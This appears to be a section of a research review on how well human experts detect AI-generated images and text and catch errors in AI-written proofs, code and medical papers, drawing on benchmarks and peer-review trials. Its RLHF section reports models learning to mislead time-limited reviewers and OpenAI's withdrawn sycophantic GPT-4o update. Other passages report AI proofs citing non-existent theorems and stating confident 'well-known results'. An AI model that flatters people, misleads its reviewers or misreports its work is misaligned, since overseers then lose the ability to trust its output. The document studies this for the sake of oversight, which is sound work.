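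The same paper notes that the bound applies to one item at a time and that detection can improve with more items. When a judge sees several independent items and knows that they all come from the same source, the total variation distance between real and AI-generated collections grows toward 1 as the number of items increases. In the example with normal curves, combining the evidence from n items multiplies d′ by √n, so sixteen items raise d′ from about 0.5 to about 2 and the best possible area under the ROC curve from 0.64 to 0.92. A journal that can examine all the figures from one laboratory therefore has a better chance of detecting AI-generated images than a referee with a single image. The gain is smaller if the figures share a source image or if only some of them are synthetic.

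Nobody knows the total variation distance for X-rays or research papers. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate from a finite sample, and their evidence that it shrinks as language models improve comes from simulated data and approximate estimates. Test results can still give a minimum, because the gap between how often a judge flags synthetic images and how often the judge flags real ones cannot exceed the distance. Wang's radiologists flagged synthetic images 37 percentage points more often than real ones, so the distance for that mix of images must be at least about 0.37, apart from sampling error.

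The blots and tumor photographs show that experts can fall far below the theoretical limit. Luo and colleagues also ran commercial detection software on their images, and the best program had an area under the curve of 0.79. By the formula, that requires a TV of at least about 0.35. The images therefore contained information about their origin that the reviewers, whose d′ was zero, did not use, perhaps because it was in traces that a human eye can't pick up.

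The bound also depends on what the reviewer compares the item with. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the human distribution can be that of one person or group. A generator might imitate western blots in general very well but not those from a particular laboratory's equipment, and a close colleague would recognize the difference. The theorem limits only judgments about origin, so a reader could still find an invalid step in an AI-written proof even if such proofs became statistically identical to human ones.

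## Can experts find the errors in AI-written proofs, code and research?

Experts catch many errors in AI-written technical work, including some subtle ones, but nobody has a good measurement of the share they miss. Studies of AI-written proofs treat the experts' verdicts as correct, so they don't count an error that every expert overlooks. The clearest measurements come from older trials in which researchers planted errors in medical papers. Journal referees found between a quarter and a third of the serious ones.

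### Why errors are harder to find than AI origin

An error in a proof rarely looks odd, whereas a radiologist can sometimes recognize an AI-made X-ray from one unusually smooth rib. A line may state an ordinary inequality that fails only because the author dropped an assumption five pages earlier. To catch the error, a reader has to remember the assumption and work through the step again, which takes time and knowledge of the subfield.

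Readers used to be able to treat muddled writing as a warning, because people who wrote clearly and used technical terms correctly had usually thought about the argument too. Language models write fluently whether or not the argument works. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of the First Proof team says the team learned from the first batch how difficult checking can be. The AI systems made mistakes that he would not expect from any human who understood the words.

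A made-up example shows how a referee's accuracy can fall when careful writing is no longer a sign of a sound paper. Suppose a referee gives equal weight to two independent cues, how careful the writing looks and how well the argument holds up, and each cue alone separates flawed papers from sound ones with a d′ of 1. Together, the cues give a d′ of √2, or about 1.41. With the threshold at the midpoint, the referee catches 76% of flawed papers and wrongly flags 24% of sound ones. If flawed papers start to look as careful as sound ones and the referee keeps the same weights and threshold, the referee still wrongly flags 24% of sound papers but catches only 50% of flawed ones, and d′ drops to 0.71. The referee would do better to ignore the writing, which would bring d′ back up to 1.

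To count the errors that reviewers miss, researchers need to know every error in the material. They can plant errors, wait for other people to find some, or pay more experts to look.

### First Proof's referees

First Proof's first batch had no formal grading, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organizers found some AI solutions nearly impossible to vet. For the second batch, they set up something close to journal peer review. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), four AI systems attempted ten research problems whose human solutions were still unpublished, and returned 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 and refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three specialists read each solution, so the average referee read about three.

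Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Only the top two grades counted as a pass, and some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them that a revision was minor if they would trust a mathematician from the field to repair the error and would not need to check the repair. After reading the reports, the editors rated 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19.

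The referees caught some errors that would have fooled a hasty reader. One solution deduced the answer in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the quoted statement was essentially the problem itself. All three referees caught this error. Another solution, to a problem about random heat flow, used a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to locate that error, and all three referees recommended rejection.

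According to the reports, the AI systems also repeatedly wrote out routine steps in detail but gave little argument for the hardest ones, claiming that a key fact followed from "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain it. The amount of detail is therefore a poor guide to which parts of a proof are sound. A referee with limited time would do better to find the hardest step first and check whether the proof justifies it.

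These referees had advantages that readers of a new AI result would lack. Human solutions existed, and the reports compare the AI proofs with them. Two of the rejected solutions were attempts to prove the opposite of the right answer, which anyone who knows the answer can easily spot. On one problem, a referee complained that a solution had borrowed from the referee's own paper without citing it, but few manuscripts are reviewed by the person whose work they copy.

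The referees could not always settle whether a claim was true. One solution to a problem about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of independence in geometry, relied on a supposedly known fact. It cited two sources for this fact, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. After spending a lot of time on the gap, the referees concluded that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected it, though the theorem may still be true.

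The second batch gives no estimate of how many errors the referees missed. Any error they overlooked is in one of the 17 passing solutions, recorded as correct. One of those solutions received good marks from all three referees, although one referee called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Agreement among referees is somewhat reassuring, but inferring accuracy from it requires assumptions about whether they make the same mistakes.

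### How large a gap counts as an error

The number of errors a referee finds also depends on what counts as an error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies. Under the first, written for olympiad solutions, a missing nontrivial argument is a substantial error even if the reader can see what the author intended. The second, for expert-level proofs, accepts sketches. A gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails.

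Suppose a proof states a hard lemma but only outlines an argument for it. A referee who flags the proof scores a hit under the first policy and a false alarm under the second. The second policy also makes the verdict depend on the referee's effort, because it treats the gap as minor until someone finds the specific obstruction. A favorable report under that policy can mean either that the proof is sound or that the referee didn't look hard enough.

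First Proof changed its scoring for the third batch, which it graded in October 2026. Thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which may help keep the quality of the writing from affecting the correctness score. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the score as the referees' mean and notes that a passing solution can still contain minor errors. A solution would therefore pass if one referee gave it 1 and the other gave it 0. The survey warns against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

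The negative scores were meant to reward systems for giving no answer instead of a wrong one. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved 9 of the 10 problems and that every solution from the one open-weight system contained major errors. Siege, a system from Anthropic, gave no answer to five problems and got three of the other five right. Abstaining reduces both the number of proofs referees have to read and the share that are flawed, so referees of the two batches saw different proportions of flawed proofs.

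### Near misses in university mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected a much larger set of expert grades on easier material. Five AI models each attempted 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics, producing more than 1,300 proofs. The 48 evaluators all had at least some doctoral-level coursework and graded only within their own fields. Where possible, two evaluators worked on each problem, and a third settled disagreements. They scored each proof on a six-step scale from 0 to 1, and 67.7% of the proofs scored at least 0.9, the threshold for a pass.

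Evaluators spent more than 1,000 hours on this work. If two people read every proof, each reading took a little over 20 minutes on average, which is enough time to check a textbook exercise but not a research paper.

In some fields, particularly analysis, many proofs scored well without passing. Gonzalez and colleagues infer that a large number received 0.75, the grade for a proof that looks sound but has a few subtle and fatal gaps. An example is confusing pointwise convergence, where a sequence of functions approaches its limit at each point separately, with uniform convergence, where it does so at the same rate everywhere. The graders caught these errors. Any similar errors they missed are in proofs they scored 0.9 or 1, and we can't tell from the published grades how many there are.

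The grading standard doesn't provide an outside check either. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem, and the human experts revised it until it matched how they would grade. They also departed from the instructions to accept steps a specialist would consider trivial, routinely taking off 0.5 to 0.75 points when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip the central argument or assumed without justification that a graph was finite. An unjustified assumption is an error by any standard, but whether an advanced theorem may replace the argument depends on the purpose of the exercise, so some deductions for doing so could count as false alarms.

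Experts could look for errors that the human graders in *QEDBENCH* missed by rereading the proofs that the graders passed but an AI judge rejected. The study compares seven AI judges with the human graders and counts every disagreement as the AI's mistake. One judge, DeepSeek-V3, rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the humans had passed. That is roughly 110 proofs, or about 8% of the total. Many of these rejections were probably wrong, since Gonzalez and colleagues describe the judge as too rigid, but any real error in these proofs is one that the human graders missed. A few new experts could reread them much faster than all 1,300.

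### One hidden assumption

In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), the mathematician who wrote each of the 77 research-level problems also grades the AI answers to it, without knowing which model produced them. Graders score each answer from 0 for no progress to 3 for a full solution. They also fill in eight yes-or-no marks for kinds of error, such as faulty logic or an invented result, and kinds of achievement. A problem's author knows it better than almost anyone, but may also be slow to accept an unfamiliar approach.

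In a small test of reliability, several judges graded the same answers. They agreed on overall progress about 90% of the time, but their agreement on the yes-or-no marks varied more. Schmitt and colleagues attribute this to those marks being subjective, since mathematicians differ on what counts as useful or insightful. Two graders can therefore give the same score for different reasons, and the matching scores won't show whether one of them misread a correct step.

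Schmitt and colleagues also describe the errors. A model typically makes only one, such as an extra assumption that turns a hard problem into an easy one, and presents it confidently as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes make the same error independently, so a user who gets matching arguments from three models may trust the answer more even though all three share the flaw. The models also almost never respond that they are stuck, even on open problems.

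*IMProofBench* includes a partial outside check on its human graders. Many problems have follow-up questions with a single correct answer, which a program can grade. One problem, for example, requires a formula that counts certain graphs and then the exact count in three cases. If a grader gave the formula full marks and the model then got the counts wrong, the grader would have reason to look again. On the 45 questions with both kinds of grade, the correlation between them was 0.51. Much of the disagreement may not be the graders' fault. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a solution can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and that guessing an answer is often much easier than deriving it.

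### Errors that come to light later

Readers can also find missed errors after proofs are published. Four days after OpenAI released its results on 372 problems in October 2026, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 14 proofs that had needed repairs and 3 that OpenAI had withdrawn, together 4.6% of the results. The paper adds that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. The figure is a minimum, because readers had only had four days to check the proofs and some topics have few specialists.

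*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tests AI verifiers on a set that includes First Proof material and 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors. The papers' authors missed these errors before posting and corrected them later. The same papers could be used to test human referees.

Such a test would have two weaknesses. It would contain only errors that somebody eventually found, which are probably easier to find than the rest. The papers being checked may also contain errors that nobody has reported, so a referee could be marked wrong for flagging a real error. The paper acknowledges the second problem and treats its count of false alarms as an upper limit.

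### Code

No available study of professional developers reviewing AI-written code is good enough to give a d′. A good experiment would give the developers a mixture of faulty and sound changes, with every fault known in advance, and count both hits and false alarms. The closest is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), in which OpenAI paid contractors to review ChatGPT's code after other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers caught fewer of the bugs than AI models did. But the study scored written critiques, not verdicts on a mixture of faulty and sound code, so the results don't include the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

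Experiments on ordinary code give a better idea of how human reviewers perform. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that the developers differed more in how readily they flagged code as vulnerable than in how well they could tell real vulnerabilities from false ones.

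In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input properly. This common weakness can let an attacker slip commands into a program. Sixty participants (41%) did not find it even after the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability, a warning reviewers don't get in ordinary work.

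Both experiments concern security, where a fault may do nothing visible until someone attacks, so they provide little evidence about bugs that make a program crash. The code they used also lacked the patterns particular to AI-written code. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI-written code is harder for people to review, because a model can produce hundreds of plausible, consistent lines containing a subtle error that only tests or exhaustive analysis would reveal. According to Monperrus, reviewers then approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass.

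Monperrus may well be right about rubber-stamp approvals, but presents no new data and cites a 2015 study of code review at Microsoft, which predates coding agents. That study found that reviews seldom caught deep logical faults and were more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. This gives little reason to expect reviewers to find more deep faults in AI-written code than in their colleagues' code.

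AI also gives reviewers more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI, and the number of proposed code changes per developer did double. Monperrus estimates that developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Reviewing twice as many changes with the same care would take 20 to 30%. If developers spent no more time on review, each change would get half as much time as before.

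The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is mildly reassuring, although the same share of twice as many changes means twice as many reversals. The share is also a weak measure of missed faults, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and they often fix the fault with another change instead. A security hole that nobody has found would not appear in the figures.

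### Planted errors in medical papers

The most direct evidence on referees comes from the *BMJ*, a medical journal that twice sent its reviewers papers with deliberate errors. *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) reports the first trial. The researchers inserted eight weaknesses in design, analysis or interpretation into a paper the journal was about to publish, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average. Sixteen percent found none, and 10% found four or more.

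These numbers are close to what you would expect if every reviewer had an independent 25% chance of noticing each error. About 10% of reviewers would then find nothing, and 11% would find at least four errors. Somewhat more reviewers actually found nothing, perhaps because some read less carefully. If a paper contained only one error of similar difficulty, about three in four reviewers would miss it.

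Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent each reviewer three papers in turn, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. Some reviewers had received training after the first paper.

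The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can undermine a whole clinical trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Finding the error probably led some reviewers to recommend rejection, and those who already disliked the paper may have looked harder. Either way, many reviewers who were willing to see the paper published had missed a serious flaw.

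Neither trial included a clean version of a paper, so neither measured a false-alarm rate. With a hit rate of 25%, d′ would be about 1 if reviewers objected to 5% of comparable sound passages, and zero if they objected to 25%. The trials also predate AI-written papers. They used errors that a competent reviewer ought to notice, but a language model may make mistakes that no experienced researcher would, such as getting the meaning of a basic definition wrong. Nobody knows whether such errors are easier or harder to find.

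### Judging safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well a judge can assess research proposals before anyone has done the work. The judge chose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs, and the researchers compared the choices with experts' labels. The researchers estimated that humans would match the labels 77% of the time.

This is a forced choice, so it converts to d′ with the formula for pairs:

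d′ = √2 × z(0.77) = 1.41 × 0.74 ≈ 1.05

With that d′, someone judging proposals good or bad one at a time would be right about 70% of the time at best. The estimate is also imprecise. If each of the 92 pairs was judged only once, the margin of error for accuracy on pairs would run from about 68% to 86%, or a d′ from 0.7 to 1.5.

The labels rest on expert judgment, so the d′ of 1.05 measures how well people reproduce other experts' opinions. It measures how well they tell good proposals from bad ones only if those opinions are right. If the field overrated a fashionable method, reviewers who also overrated it would score higher than those who judged it correctly. The task also differs from finding errors, because both proposals in a pair may be sound or both may be flawed.

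### What happens when models learn from approval

Many AI developers use reviewers' judgments to train models as well as to check them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Because this training rewards approval, it rewards correctness only to the extent that the raters can recognize it.

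A model can win more approval in two ways. It can give more correct answers, or it can make its wrong answers harder to catch. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 10% of correct answers throughout:

| | Before training | Errors become more convincing | More answers become correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 100 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Share of flawed answers caught | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Answers approved, of 100 | 65 | 75 | 75 |
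| Share of approved answers that are correct | 69% | 60% | 84% |

The two kinds of training raise approval by the same amount, so no one can tell from the approval rate which one took place. In the first case, the reviewers have become less useful even though they haven't changed, because the errors they could recognize are gone and only those they can't recognize remain. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, since training reinforces whatever features correlated with approval.

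Wen and colleagues found this effect in an early experiment (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). Ordinary training on approval made models better at convincing people with limited time that their answers to reading questions and programming tasks were right, but no better at the tasks themselves. People approved more wrong answers as a result. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but the models are now old, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems.

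In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Flattery is easier to notice than a false lemma, so the case is only indirect evidence about how well experts check technical work.

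Replacing the human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem if the judges also respond to appearances. Two of the seven judges that Gonzalez and colleagues tested gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were about 0.16 and 0.17, so typesetting density accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in each judge's scores. But over many rounds of training, a model can learn to exploit even a small preference.

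Developers can avoid this weakness where a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code, because a convincing style doesn't affect the outcome. The third First Proof batch suggests that strong performance in mathematics doesn't depend on pleasing the reader. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil, the academic system that solved 9 of the 10 problems, received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its responses.

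## Does expertise help with unfamiliar fakes?

Knowing a subject helps people recognize AI-generated images of it, but beyond a basic level, more years in the profession don't reliably help. In two small studies, the more experienced doctors did worse. People who often use language models for writing are the best at recognizing AI-generated text. These findings are only about telling whether something is AI-generated. Finding an error in a proof or a study still takes knowledge of the subject.

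### Why experience might not carry over

Experts know what is possible in their field. A radiologist knows how ribs attach to the spine, and a chemist knows which bonds an atom can form. An image generator learns what typical pictures look like, so it can produce anatomy that looks right but never occurs in a real patient. Only someone who knows the subject is likely to notice. That knowledge should remain useful when a new generator appears, because the biology stays the same.

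Experts developed their skill on genuine items. A dermatologist who misdiagnoses a real patient may find out when the treatment fails, but one who accepts a synthetic photograph as real has no patient to follow up and never learns of the mistake. Experts have also learned to accept many oddities, because genuine images can show rare anatomy or the effects of poor lighting and faulty equipment.

To judge origin as well as possible, a person must know what both genuine and AI-made items look like, but most experts know only the genuine ones. Suppose some feature of genuine images varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI-made images have the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.5, because the generator produces typical cases too often. An expert who flags any image more than 2 away from the average will flag 4.6% of the genuine images and almost none of the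 fakes. A reader who has learned that the fakes are too typical can instead flag every image within 0.5 of the average, which catches 68% of the fakes but also flags 38% of the genuine images (a d′ of about 0.8).

### When experience produces skill

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why researchers who studied decisions found that experts made many errors, while cognitive scientists found experts superior to novices in almost every way. Shanteau argued that both groups were right about the experts they had studied, because the tasks differed, and that knowledge, temperament, thinking skills and good strategies are not enough for competence if the task is unsuitable.

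Kahneman and Klein reached a similar view from opposing starting points in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the situation offers valid cues and the expert has had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how.

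Skill can also vary between tasks within one profession, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Experts who check technical evidence for fakes face a similar problem, because their years of feedback came from a different task with the same material.

Recognizing AI-made images meets the first condition only partly at best, since valid cues often exist but change from one generator to the next. The second condition is usually not met, because few professionals ever see fakes that are labeled as fake.

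### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners show what practice can achieve on a suitable task. *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy, 2011) compared 37 qualified examiners from five Australian police organizations with 37 undergraduates. Each person judged 36 pairs of prints. One print in each pair was a simulated crime-scene print, and the other came from the same finger, a different finger chosen at random, or a different finger with a very similar pattern. The researchers found the similar prints by searching the national police database.

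The examiners recognized 92% of the matching pairs and wrongly declared a match for only 3 of the 444 similar pairs (0.7%), which gives a d′ of about 3.9. The students wrongly declared a match for 55% of the similar pairs.

Most of the examiners' advantage lies in rejecting prints that nearly match. *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* reports a test in which 36 examiners and 36 novices had 20 seconds for each pair. Both groups recognized 71% of the matches, but the examiners mistook only 8.5% of the non-matching pairs for matches, while the novices mistook 50%. These rates give a d′, a measure of the ability to tell matches from non-matches, of about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.6 for the novices.

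The skill takes years to develop and then levels off. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* (Thompson, Tangen and Searston, 2014) describes a test in which trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience were about as accurate as qualified examiners with an average of 17.5 years. New trainees, who had taken a five-week course or worked for six months, were no better than novices at telling similar prints apart, but they were more reluctant to declare a match.

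Fingerprint examiners constantly compare matching and nonmatching prints, so they can learn how the two differ. A radiologist may have read a hundred thousand genuine scans without seeing one labeled fake. Examiners also get imperfect feedback, since nobody knows for certain whose finger left a real crime-scene print. But Thompson and colleagues attribute the examiners' skill to their huge memory of both kinds of pair, and doctors have no such memory of AI-made images.

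### Students who had studied tissue

In the largest test of subject knowledge, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) compared 526 students who had experience of histology, the study of tissue under a microscope, with 290 who had none. *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* used histology because most people have never seen histological images, which made this comparison possible. The groups were similar in age and education, which makes it less likely that one of them simply knew more about AI.

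The researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on photographs of stained mouse kidney tissue. Each student then judged eight genuine and eight artificial images. Students with histology experience were right 69.3% of the time, and the others 54.5%. The counts for each kind of image give a d′ of about 1.0 for the experienced students and 0.2 for the rest, with almost no bias toward either answer in either group. These figures appear to count skipped images as errors. Excluding them raises the scores to about 70% and 56% and barely changes the gap.

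Half of the fakes came from a generator trained on only 3 real images, and half from one trained on 15. The second set was harder to recognize. The odds ratios that Hartung and colleagues report imply roughly these results:

| Students | Fakes from 3 images: hit rate | d′ | Fakes from 15 images: hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With histology experience | 76% | 1.2 | 63% | 0.8 |
| Without | 62% | 0.4 | 49% | 0.1 |

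Better fakes lowered everyone's score, but the experienced students kept a lead of about 0.8 in d′. On the better fakes, the students without experience were practically guessing. This is good evidence that subject knowledge helps, at least against a generator trained on very few examples. The lead might be smaller against a generator trained on thousands of slides, which might reproduce the details that the experienced students relied on.

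The students also varied in accuracy. Ten of the experienced students classified all 16 images correctly. If every student had the group's average accuracy, we would expect only one or two to do so. Some students evidently knew or noticed something that the rest did not.

The "experts" in the paper's title were mostly undergraduates with an average age of 23. Hartung and colleagues plausibly expect a pathologist or an experienced researcher to do better, but in the two studies that compared junior with senior doctors, the junior doctors did better.

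### Seven less experienced endoscopists

In the polyp study, endoscopists caught 66% of the AI-generated images. Sodmann and colleagues compared the 46 participants who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies with the seven who had performed between 400 and 1,000. The less experienced group was more accurate (P < 0.001). Both groups recognized real polyps about equally well, so the less experienced group must have caught more of the fakes.

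Seven endoscopists are too few to support much of a conclusion. An endoscopist whose true accuracy is 73% will often score several points higher or lower on a test of 40 images. The average score of seven endoscopists would have a margin of error of about 5 points even if all endoscopists were equally skilled, and differences in skill make the margin wider.

There are two reasons to doubt that the very small P value rules out luck. First, if the test compared one score per person, a value that small would mean that an endoscopist from the group of seven would outscore one from the larger group in about nine of every ten pairings, a remarkable gap between two groups of practicing specialists. Second, the study's margins of error are suspiciously narrow. It gives a range of 65% to 67% for the hit rate, but 1,060 fully independent judgments would give about 63% to 69%. If the same problem affected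 the comparison between the groups, the true P value is larger.

Even a real difference would not show that knowledge of polyps is useless, because the study compares experienced doctors with more experienced ones. Someone who has performed 400 colonoscopies already knows what a polyp looks like. The seven may also have been younger and more familiar with AI-generated images, which Sodmann and colleagues did not measure. Tordjman's study found no link between radiologists' years of experience and their accuracy. The safest assumption is that seniority makes little difference in either direction among qualified doctors.

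### One picture of vitiligo

Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues found a more striking reversal in *When expertise fails* (2026). They showed 31 dermatologists four images of faces with vitiligo, a disease that destroys the skin's pigment cells and leaves white patches. Three were real photographs, and the fourth was the first image ChatGPT-5 produced when asked for a patient with vitiligo. The dermatologists did not know how many were fake.

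Eight of the nine residents, who were still in training, flagged the AI image. Only 8 of the 22 experienced dermatologists did, and the three leading vitiligo specialists among them all missed it. The overall accuracy of each group also shows how often its members wrongly flagged real photographs:

| Dermatologists | Flagged the AI image | Flagged real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 8 of 9 | 12 of 27 (44%) |
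| Senior dermatologists | 8 of 19 | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| Leading specialists | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 (67%) |

The experienced dermatologists flagged about 55% of the images they saw, the same share as the residents, so they were not too trusting. But they flagged the real photographs more often than the fake one. Shapiro and colleagues hypothesize that the experts recognized the disease so quickly that they didn't stop to question the picture. That could explain why they accepted the AI image, but not why they rejected so many real ones.

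The real photographs may have misled the specialists. The pictures came from a stock-photo site, a news article and a patient-information page, and the researchers did not control the lighting or resolution. Specialists used to clinical photographs might find such pictures odd, so the AI image could have looked more like their idea of a typical case than the photographs of real patients did.

The study cannot settle this because it used a single AI image. Adding more dermatologists would give a better estimate of how many people this image fools, but would reveal nothing about other images. A second image with a different flaw might have fooled the residents and not the specialists. The result is also statistically fragile, because if one more resident had missed the image, the P value would have been about 0.05 instead of the reported 0.015.

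Age is another possible explanation, because the residents were all younger than the experienced dermatologists. The residents may have had sharper eyesight or spent more time looking at AI-generated pictures. Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate these effects from those of clinical experience.

### Having the knowledge and not using it

After the dermatologists answered, the researchers told them which image was fake and asked what gave it away. All three leading specialists pointed to the hair. Vitiligo often destroys the pigment cells in hair follicles too, so hair growing from a white patch tends to turn white. In the AI image, the eyebrows, mustache and stubble were dark even where the skin beneath had lost its color. One specialist also noticed a rectangular block of pigment beside the nose and a perfectly straight white band down the face.

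None of the residents mentioned the hair or the rectangular block. They cited the texture or "digital noise", or had only a general sense that something looked off. Even without the biology, they reached the right answer, which the specialists missed despite their knowledge.

One reason is that diagnosis and authentication involve different questions. A dermatologist diagnosing a disease from a photograph looks for features that distinguish vitiligo from similar conditions. The color of the eyebrows may not matter once the diagnosis is clear. To authenticate the picture, the dermatologist would have to ask whether all its details could occur together in one patient. Doctors have little reason to ask that in practice, because they usually see the patient in person.

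Expertise can even make people worse at noticing things their usual task does not require. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked fingerprint analysts and novices to compare six pairs of prints and hid the outline of a gorilla in the last pair. When the gorilla covered most of the print and looked like thickened ridges, 9 of 20 novices noticed it but only 2 of 20 analysts did. The analysts spent about twice as long on that pair, and across the six pairs they were right 93% of the time, compared with 69% for the novices. They had learned to ignore ridge thickness because it varies with how hard the same finger presses.

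That result includes people who mentioned the gorilla only when asked afterward. When only those who mentioned it during the comparison are counted, the difference between the groups was not significant. The result also depended on where the gorilla was. When a small one sat near the edge of the print, 6 of 20 analysts and 4 of 20 novices noticed it. In an earlier study that Robson and Tangen describe, 4 of 24 radiologists noticed a gorilla in a set of lung scans, while no novice did. Expertise seems to make people less likely to notice an anomaly that resembles variation they have learned to disregard.

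The specialists' explanations are weaker evidence of unused knowledge than they seem. Kahneman and Klein cite research showing that people can think of more criticisms once told that an outcome is certain. A specialist who knows that a picture is fake will look for faults and probably find some. The researchers could have tested this by telling a few specialists that a genuine photograph was fake and counting the "impossibilities" they named. Several specialists had already judged genuine photographs to be fake, presumably for reasons they found convincing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the AI models in the study, also called the AI image real, then named all five faults on the researchers' list once told that it was fake.

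Dark hair in a white patch is not strictly impossible either. Shapiro and colleagues write that vitiligo "often" whitens the hair, which implies that some real patients keep dark hair. The straight band and the rectangular block are better grounds for suspicion, but only one of the three specialists mentioned them.

### People who know how the models write

The residents' answers point to a different kind of expertise, familiarity with what AI systems produce. The best evidence about it comes from research on AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read 60 nonfiction articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Five often used language models for writing or editing, while the other four used them only for other purposes or not at all.

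| Freelancers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five who often wrote with AI | 92.7% | 3% to 4% | about 3.2 |
| Four who did not | 56.7% | about 52% | about 0.1 |

This gap is far larger than the one between the histology students. The researchers had not trained the participants or told them which answers were right, so the frequent users had picked up the signs through their own work, perhaps because they knew which passages a model had written and often had to edit them. That is close to the practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

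The other four had many mistaken theories about AI writing. They took any unusual or fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The four also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but the human articles contained more small mistakes.

The sample was only nine people, and the researchers formed their idea partly from the results. In the first group of five freelancers, the one who edited AI text every day did almost perfectly and the rest did poorly. The researchers then recruited four more people with a background like that freelancer's, and all four did well. Only the results from those four test the idea, and they support it.

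The frequent users also judged articles from newer or different models, and most still detected the fakes well, but one did badly. This reader caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, and none of those o1-pro wrote after the researchers told it how to avoid the usual signs. o1-pro used contractions and casual language, which this reader took as evidence of a human author. Another reader, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, caught 80% of its articles but also flagged 30% of the human ones. That reader's d′ fell from about 3.8 for GPT-4o to 1.3 for Claude. Three others who had never used Claude still caught at least 97% of its articles.

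Of the two readers who struggled, one relied heavily on vocabulary and the other on formality. Knowing many signs is therefore safer than knowing one well. All the models in this study are now old, so it doesn't show how the same readers would do with the models of late 2026.

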